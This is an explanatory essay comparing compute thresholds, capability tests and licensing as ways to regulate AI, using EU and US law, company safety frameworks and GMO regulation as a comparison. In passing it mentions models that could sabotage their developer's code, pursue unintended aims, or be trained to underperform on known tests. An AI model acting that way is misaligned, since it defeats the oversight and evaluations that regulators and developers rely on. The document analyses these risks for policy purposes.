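# What compute thresholds, capability tests and licensing assume about AI risk

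## The three kinds of rule and how to read what they assume

Governments and AI companies want to give extra scrutiny to AI models that could do serious harm, so they need a way to identify them. Most rules so far use one of three methods. A compute threshold is based on how much arithmetic was used to train a model. A capability test examines what the model can do. Licensing forbids training or release until a public authority approves.

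Ranking models by training compute can give a different order from ranking them by capability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that GPT-5 very probably took less computation to train but did better on coding, search and many other useful tasks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the speeds such chips usually sustain, that is roughly 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at or above the threshold. GPT-5 probably falls below it. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this placement is a guess, though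 a fairly good one. If it is right, a rule based on that threshold covers GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

Anthropic supplied firmer evidence in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Any model at the 2026 frontier is well ahead of GPT-4.5. The compute figure includes the later stages of training, according to a company clarification that a pseudonymous LessWrong user relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure is compatible with larger training runs still producing better models.

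### How developers make a large model

A large language model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text, has it assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and slightly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Researchers measure the result by pretraining loss, which is the average, over text the model has not seen, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct fragment. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

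Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but is otherwise awkward to use. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning.

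Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes some computation, and a user who lets the model reason at length, or runs many copies on one problem, uses more and often gets better results. Training compute, the total FLOP used to make the model, includes none of this computation.

Until about September 2024, Epoch AI estimates, most large models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. Developers then found ways to scale up the later training that made tripling its compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is rough, since it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark, but it explains why GPT-5 was smaller than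 GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under commercial pressure, partly because it seems to have judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, as Epoch's Josh You told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It lacked the time and spare chips to apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, so it used them heavily on a smaller one.

### The three rules

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP set in law, and a developer whose training run exceeds it takes on legal duties. California's law requires developers above its threshold to publish information about a new model when they release it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Neither law forbids anything merely because a model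 is large. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate the FLOP from its chips and schedule before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what the model will be able to do.

A capability test starts from a dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Its designers write tests for that ability and decide in advance what a given result will trigger. Companies' published safety frameworks mostly work like this. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. So far companies have run most of these tests on their own models under their own policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting much of this into law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines his proposal, which includes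 compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

Licensing requires a developer to persuade an official before going ahead. If the regulator does nothing, the developer must wait, whereas a developer whose model is below a compute threshold or has raised no concerns in a capability test can proceed. Medicines and airliners need this kind of approval before they reach the public. The case for licensing is strongest where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

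In practice, the three kinds of rule overlap. A licensing authority has to decide which models need a licence, and the obvious ways to decide are a compute threshold or a capability test. So the useful comparison is often within a single scheme, between what brings a model under it, what officials then learn about the model, and what they can do.

### What an instrument carries with it

People who write such rules usually discuss them as tools and ask which one catches the most dangerous models at the least cost. An older strand of political science took much the same view. Christopher Hood's *The Tools of Government* (1986) sorted policy instruments by the resource a government draws on: its central place in information networks, its legal authority, its money or its organisation. Lester Salamon's 2002 book, also called *The Tools of Government*, added the grants, contracts and guarantees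 through which modern states get others to do their work. On this view, studying instruments helps a government choose a good one for its goal.

The French political sociologists Lascoumes and Le Galès (2007) thought this left out the interesting part. In *Introduction: Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments*, they criticized a tendency in the literature, which they called functionalist, to treat instruments as natural objects that are simply available, so that the only remaining question is how effective they are. They called Hood's work important, and they granted that Salamon paid attention to the justifications people give for choosing one instrument over another. They made two claims of their own.

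Choosing a policy instrument means taking a position on what needs controlling, who is responsible for it and what will change their behaviour. Lascoumes and Le Galès call every instrument "a condensed form of knowledge about social control and ways of exercising it". Their example fits AI well. When a state requires people to seek authorisation before an activity, or to declare it afterwards, it marks the activity as a source of danger that officials should watch, and it usually gives an administrative service new powers to watch it.

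They also separated three levels that people conflate in everyday talk: the instrument (such as statutory regulation or a census), the technique that implements it (a type of law, a statistical classification), and the small device within the technique (one category, one kind of obligation, the presence or absence of a sanction). For AI, statutory regulation is the instrument and a compute threshold is the technique. The number 10^26 and the clause that defines which operations count toward it are devices. Much of the theory is in these devices, in drafting that few people outside the field read.

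They also claim that instruments have effects of their own, whatever their stated purpose, and they list three. Instruments create inertia, because people organise themselves around them (the root of what later writers call entrenchment). They fix a picture of the issue. They also rank the variables, so that some explanations come easily and others hardly at all. One case in the collection that the article introduces is a French method of tracking civil-service pay through the total wage bill. Officials devised it in the 1960s as a calculation method, but over the following decades it became an unobtrusive way to hold pay down, and its drawbacks became plain only in the 1990s. Another example is crime figures. Some twenty years of argument over recorded delinquency had led French police, courts and politicians to an explanation linking youth, violence and immigrant districts, which they found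 very hard to abandon.

This approach is a good source of questions to ask about a rule, but it is not a way to predict what the rule will do. The collection has four case studies, which the editors picked because they illustrate the approach, and they say they cannot yet generalise from them. Later scholars have not solved this problem. Capano and Engeli complain that the field still has no shared understanding of what policy instruments are or what effects they produce.

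### Whose theory is it?

A reader can find a theory in any rule, including a theory that none of the rule's writers held. Legislators may have chosen 10^26 FLOP because the number was round, or because it exempted every small firm that had written to them. Turnbull's *The politics of policy design* describes nearly the same disagreement among scholars. Some, such as Guy Peters, define policy design as conscious thought applied to a problem. Others, who study "policy work", hold that officials act from habit and institutional instinct as much as from intention, and that nobody can separate these influences. If they are right, there may be no theory behind the rule to recover.

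Lascoumes and Le Galès unintentionally strengthen the objection when they suggest that people agree on methods more easily than on goals. A threshold may pass *because* its supporters do not share a theory. One supporter might fear engineered viruses while another wants a light rule in place before a heavier one arrives, and both vote for the same threshold.

The best reply is to treat a rule's assumptions as conditions for its success, whether or not anyone believed them. A rule sorts cases the same way whatever its drafters thought, so one can ask what would have to be true of the world for that sorting to serve the purpose written into the law, and evidence can bear on the answer.

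Many theories could justify the same rule, so a fair reading takes the weakest assumption that would make the rule work, though a critic will be tempted to pick the least plausible one. A compute threshold needs to assume only that few dangerous models fall below the line and that those above it are worth examining more closely. It need not assume that computation is dangerous in itself or that danger rises smoothly with every extra operation. The weaker assumption is much harder to refute, and it is the one that GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models cast doubt on.

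Lascoumes and Le Galès sometimes go further and suggest that an observer can learn more from the choice of instrument than from people's own accounts of their motives. That may be true in particular cases, but the text of a rule cannot show it. Showing it takes archives and interviews, as in the study of French pay.

### A trial case: genetically modified crops

European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is a good place to try the method, because its drafters wrote down their reasons and the United States chose differently. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Its annexes list techniques. Injecting DNA prepared outside the organism counts as genetic modification, but in vitro fertilisation does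 not. Mutagenesis, the long-standing practice of treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, counts, but the directive exempts its products. *Biosafety worldwide*, on the Belgian site biosafety.be, describes this as a deliberate choice to regulate the use of particular techniques.

This sorting protects health and the environment only if less familiar techniques are riskier and long use is decent evidence of safety. The preamble gives very nearly that reason for the exemptions, which cover techniques with many conventional applications and "a long safety record". It justifies the licence differently. Living things reproduce and cross borders, and the effects of releasing them may be irreversible, so nobody may release a GMO without prior consent. The technique determines only who must apply for that consent. Assessors then judge each case by the organism and the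 environment that will receive it.

The arrangement came under strain with CRISPR, a tool described in 2012 that lets plant breeders make one chosen change to a plant's DNA. Irradiating a seed might produce the same change, along with many unwanted ones. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with the new mutagenesis techniques fall under the GMO rules. Two plants with the same mutation could now be regulated quite differently because of how the mutation was made.

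In American policy, by contrast, regulators look at the characteristics of the end product. SourceWatch's *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* lists this as the first tenet, on the grounds that the procedure used to make the product is not significant enough to justify scrutiny by itself. Existing agencies therefore divide the work by type of hazard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides that plants produce, the Food and Drug Administration handles food safety, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees engineered organisms.

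The contrast is less sharp than in textbooks. USDA acts under its power to keep out plant pests, but its rules apply to certain organisms made by genetic engineering, so the technique is part of what triggers regulation there too (Congressional Research Service, *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2026). In a 2020 rule, the department exempted some engineered plants because conventional breeding could have produced them. A federal court struck down the whole rule in December 2024, and the department returned to its older procedures in early 2025 (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*).

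Europe, meanwhile, has moved towards regulating the product. Under a regulation adopted in June 2026, plants from the new techniques will count as conventional if they have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and if officials verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GMO rules (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The Parliament's announcement, which Europe Sun carried as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how breeders made them. At Parliament's request, legislators kept an exception for plants engineered to tolerate herbicide or produce insecticide, which cannot count as conventional however small the edit. That exception reflects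 a theory about traits and farming, not technique. The European Commission says the new rules will apply only from 17 July 2028, about ten years after the court's ruling.

A compute threshold resembles the 2001 directive. It is based on how a developer made the model, and it is easy to apply in advance, but it fails when a new method produces the same result. A capability test is closer to the American tenet. But a laboratory can sequence a plant's DNA and compare it with the parent's, while nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. Regulators who move from process to product in AI therefore replace a fact they can check directly with one they have to draw out through testing.

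### Five questions

Put to any rule about AI models, the following questions bring out most of what it takes for granted.

1. What does the rule count? Even "training compute" is unsettled. Epoch AI means the final training run, yet it thinks that OpenAI probably spent more compute on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments go into the sum, since the company's research computing bill rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it is unclear whose total the large model's compute belongs to. Other measures bring other theories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomed the idea and warned of the drawbacks of loss as a limit. A limit on loss alone would leave out reinforcement learning,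 the stage that carried GPT-5.

2. When does it count? Officials can look before training, after training, at release or during use. 机器之心 picked out three points in Anthropic's charts for internal models from August, September and November 2026. None had reached the public, and the last scored well above the best model the company sells. A rule that begins at release would not touch any of them, whatever Anthropic's own staff were doing with them.

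3. Who does the counting? Developers know their own totals and often keep them private. When Epoch AI set out to list the models above 10^25 FLOP, it had to search benchmark tables for models that scored as well as ones it already knew to be over the line. This is sensible detective work, but it uses capability to find compute, so it gets less reliable as the two come apart.

4. What follows from the count? The same number can lead to a form, a safeguard, a delay or a refusal, and the assumptions have to be sturdier as the consequence gets heavier. If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a reporting rule costs its developer some paperwork. A licensing rule could cost it the product.

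5. What falls outside? For GMOs the answer still includes whole kingdoms of life: Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that the 2026 reform opens no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. For AI, backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would monitor only the biggest clusters of chips. If frontier models now need fewer than 10^26 operations, the clusters that nobody is watching may soon be big enough to train one.

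## The case for training compute: danger grows with scale

Proponents of compute thresholds saw several weaknesses in them from the start. Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but warned that better methods would let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, and that pretraining might one day matter less. They still judged compute the best available way to decide which models a regulator should look at first. The Institute for Law and AI made much the same case to lawyers in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

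### From operations to danger

More training compute lowers a model's loss, and lower loss usually makes the model more capable. A more capable model does more harm if somebody misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer never intended. More people also use it and rely on it more heavily, so its ordinary mistakes do more harm too.

The link from compute to loss is the best established. Across many training runs, loss has fallen along a smooth curve as compute grew, if developers increased the amount of text and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in proportion. Researchers call these curves scaling laws, but they are patterns in past data and may not continue.

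Abilities improve less smoothly with scale than loss does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, until scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Such jumps are a large part of the case that defenders of thresholds make. They argue that if abilities can appear unexpectedly at a new scale, a model larger than any before it should be examined even when nobody knows what to look for. Sceptics answer that the jump comes from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum makes steady improvement look like a sudden leap. That may well be so, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because an attacker who needs working code also gains nothing from code that nearly works.

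The link from ability to harm is the weakest, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how well institutions cope with an attack, and whether the same model helps defenders more than attackers. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and even decent correlations weaken when they are chained together. Suppose each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is an invented figure and a generous one for the link to harm. If the errors in each link were independent of the errors in the others, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

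A crude proxy can still be a useful filter, and they defend compute only as a filter. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Compute should determine who must notify the government and test their model, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They would also let a threshold trigger some security measures as a precaution, provided that the developer may drop them after showing that they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use such filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

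Anyone who prefers to test models directly still needs a way to choose which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument in autumn 2024, soon after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a compute threshold and asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead. Without a filter, it argued, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations, nearly all on models that foreseeably pose no catastrophic risk, and only the largest companies could afford them. The article limits its claim to "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might, such as real help with a biological weapon. It concedes that compute thresholds do little about fake sexual images or racial bias.

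### What a regulator gains by counting

A developer has to plan a model's total training compute before training starts, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A compute threshold can therefore trigger duties that matter during training, such as guarding the model against theft, from the start. Capability tests can't trigger them that early, because there is nothing to test until the model at least partly exists.

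Developers also find it hard to reduce a model's training compute without making it less capable. With the same methods, a company cannot produce the same model using a tenth of the operations, whereas it could choose easy capability tests or train a model to do badly on a known one. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that methods improve, but they class this as natural progress, not evasion. The distinction is fair when deciding whom to punish. It matters much less for public safety, because a dangerous model below the threshold goes unexamined whether its developer found better methods or evaded the rule.

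Outsiders can sometimes check how much computation a developer used, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can confirm a customer's rough total without seeing the model's design or training text. The US Commerce Department took up this idea in January 2024, when it proposed that cloud providers identify and report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The check is much weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer holds the records.

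### Two ways to count FLOP

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed that the run really achieves (its utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 30% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

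That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26. The same chips would need roughly 386 days to reach the American one. Utilisation is the least certain part of the estimate, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 60% utilisation, the total would double.

The architecture method works from the model:

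FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or word fragment. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.) A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 14.4 trillion tokens needs 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.44 × 10^13) operations, which is again about 2.6 × 10^25. A developer can do this calculation before renting any chips. An auditor with billing records would use the hardware method, and a wide gap between the two results would suggest that somebody had left something out.

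The formula suits pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from, which adds roughly two operations per parameter for every token it writes, including tokens in attempts that the developer discards. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the scaling laws describe only pretraining, later training usually took about 1% as much compute (at most about 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model), and counting it would require developers to measure again after every small adjustment. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the compute for everything that improves the model before deployment, including the production of synthetic training text. The choice hardly changed any total in 2024, but it can change totals a great deal now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, so the EU's definition is now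 the more suitable one.

The same arithmetic shows which developers can afford to cross each threshold. Running ten thousand chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours, which cost about $43 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume. They estimate about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Those estimates imply chips more than twice as fast as the example's; at the example's speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million. A well-funded start-up can reach the European threshold of 10^25 at either price, and the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. So the claim that thresholds spare small developers held fairly well for the American threshold but rather badly for the European one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise its threshold to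 ease the burden on local firms.

### The two founding rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences (the letter codes of DNA and proteins). Developers had to tell the government about current or planned work on such models, describe how they protected the weights from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw out harmful behaviour. Heim and Koessler read the order as not requiring anyone to run those tests, though a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible.

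The Commerce Department had the power to revise the thresholds, and in September 2024 it proposed a regulation to implement the reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the general threshold may have covered no finished model for much of the time it was in force.

The European rule uses compute less directly. Article 51 of the AI Act attaches "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it, and may argue in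 the same notification that the model lacks these capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day the developer is told of the decision; if it refuses, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

A developer can use benchmark results to argue that its model should be released from the rules its training compute triggered, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Bringing a model under those rules when it falls below the compute threshold is harder. The Commission may designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact equal those of the leading models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first, and nobody is required to test it.

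The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it reads these provisions. Developers may use either counting method, but their estimate must be within 30% of the true figure, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. For the example above, a 30% margin runs from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25, entirely above the 10^25 threshold. If a developer's estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be on either side of it.

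The guidelines also use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The test is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech does not qualify however large it is, and a smaller model with wide abilities can qualify.

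Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If it cannot know or estimate that total and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. By contrast, anything the original developer does to its model after the main training run counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

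The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, drafted the rule on the assumption that no existing modification would reach the systemic-risk threshold, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The rule therefore spares many small firms, but it also assumes that making a model more dangerous by modifying it takes a lot of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives reason to doubt this, citing methods that improve a model's abilities as much as five to thirty times more training compute would, at far lower cost.

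The guidelines are the Commission's basis for enforcement, but they do not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, gives 10^23 as the current figure. It says the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed rules for high-risk uses and banned apps that undress people in pictures, but it mentions no change to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By April, experts and several governments had called for a new threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold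 a looming test* (2026).

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI both explain these figures by the models that existed at the time, and neither derives them from a measurement of harm. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by outside estimates. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covers GPT-4, as well as Google's Gemini Ultra, while a threshold of 10^26 was above every model known at the time.

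Some earlier proposals set the threshold at the level of the leading models of the time. Others set it above anything already deployed, suggesting 10^26 or 10^27. The Biden order took the second approach. The EU took the first, as did the British government, whose definition of "frontier AI" for its 2023 safety summit included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold of 10^25 makes sense for a regulator who thinks systems like ChatGPT, with all their later training, already deserve examination, while 10^26 makes sense for one who thinks no existing system has worrying abilities. The compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two governments' thresholds amounted to only about 20 months of growth. Heim and Koessler thought that, at that rate, the exact method of counting compute hardly mattered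 either. But if the totals level off near a threshold, a developer's choice of method could decide which side of it a model falls on.

### What the two rules take for granted

Both rules count operations regardless of what the training was for. This makes sense if danger is general, so that a model good enough at everything will also be good at dangerous things. The biological clause in the American order allows for the possibility that danger can be narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute compared with a leading language model. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more.

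The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one, which is odd if scale is not what makes such models dangerous. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the biological threshold made sense, because hardly anyone had studied scaling laws in biology and because so many groups could afford to train a model above a low threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that officials would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological. The order also had no separate threshold for chemistry, although MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours after its users set it to look for poisons.

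Training compute thresholds also assume that the danger is present when training ends. Extra inference, or a connection to other software, can make a model more capable afterwards without adding to its training compute. Heim and Koessler proposed a safety buffer that would set the threshold perhaps ten times lower to allow for such improvements, though they doubted that these could make a model more capable than rivals with orders of magnitude more pretraining. The EU's rule covers slightly more of a model's life than its wording suggests, because the European Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product or service it provides to others. This might include some models that nobody outside the company can buy.

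Both the American order and the AI Act rely on developers to count their own training compute, which works best when there are few developers. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the Institute's article appeared. The American order required only reports from developers over its threshold. The AI Act also requires them to reduce risks and secure their models, and Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is a suitable basis for these requirements only if the detailed codes adjust the safeguards to the test results.

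The case for compute thresholds has two possible aims, which require moving the threshold in opposite directions. If the aim is to cover models with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach that ability. If the aim is to cover whatever is new and unexamined, it should rise with the leading models. Transformer proposed testing the generation after GPT-4 and raising the threshold again if nothing dangerous turned up. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also favours a rising threshold, since it refers to the most advanced models and not to any particular harm. But under a rising threshold, a model could escape the rule even if it had the same dangerous ability as one covered two years earlier, cost less and was available to many more people. Lowering the threshold, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge,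 would bring in start-ups and university groups, and sparing them was one of the main reasons for counting compute.

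## The case for capability tests: danger lies in what a model can do

A compute threshold has to rise or fall over time because compute is only a proxy for the danger people fear. A capability test checks for that danger directly. A rule based on such a test covers a small model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, but not a huge model that cannot. Better training methods do not make the rule obsolete, because help with a weapon is just as dangerous from a model trained with 10^24 operations as from one trained with 10^26.

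A test result also points to the right safeguard, which a FLOP count cannot do. A model that is good at virology needs filters on what the public can ask it. A model that could sabotage its own developer's code needs monitoring inside the company, because public filters would not prevent the sabotage.

Capability rules are also easier to agree on, because they impose a duty on a developer only if its model can do a specified thing. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it ever will, can accept the same rule. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help with a weapon gives up little by agreeing to a duty that applies only if one does.

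### From the first frameworks to Seoul

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. OpenAI followed with a framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release the model at all. Google DeepMind published its first framework the same month.

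The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, later compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities, although every test result depends on it. GovAI notes that legislators in California, New York and the EU have since built on these policies.

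### The current frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) describes each capability threshold in words. For each one, it lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic will not commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally, arguing that a careful company that stops to add protections may lose the lead to careless ones. The policy names no tests because Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which ones will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

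The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines two capability levels. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. In May, when OpenAI published a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). Axios reported in August that a rewrite was coming.

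Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since 17 April, mainly uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company added no further protections. "Early-warning" tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections earlier still. The April version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed this addition and a stricter security standard, but criticised the thin section on governance and the reliance on the company's own judgment.

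### One trigger, step by step

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is a good one to follow from start to finish.

A capability test starts with a threat scenario. Somebody with, say, an undergraduate science degree wants to make and release a known pathogen or poison but lacks the know-how to get past the points where amateurs fail. The choice of scenario shapes much of the test, because a well-funded weapons programme lacks different things. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, where a well-resourced team without the model's help would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

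The capability threshold turns the scenario into a description of a model, one that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic does not quantify "significantly", but for the new weapons threshold it says testers should compare the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if testers compared each new model with the ones already on sale, every model could pass as a small step while the steps added up.

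Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use proxies. They can set the model exam questions on laboratory methods, give it troubleshooting problems that stop beginners, or compare novices who plan a task with and without its help. These proxies can badly underestimate the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon takes ten independent steps and a novice succeeds at each half the time. The novice completes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. If the model raises the success rate to 70% per step, a test of single steps shows a modest gain, but the chance of completing all ten rises to about 28 in 1,000, nearly thirty times as high. Proxies can also overstate the danger. If one step needs practised hands and novices almost always fail it, they will rarely complete the weapon, however much the model helps with the other nine.

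The next step is elicitation, where Anthropic has aimed since 2024 to match the effort that real attackers would make. Two basic techniques are to let the model reason step by step before it answers, and to let it try many times and keep the best attempt. Repeated attempts make a large difference, since a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will solve it at least once in twenty attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). In a 2024 review of its own compliance, kept on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques like these, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models' abilities was low.

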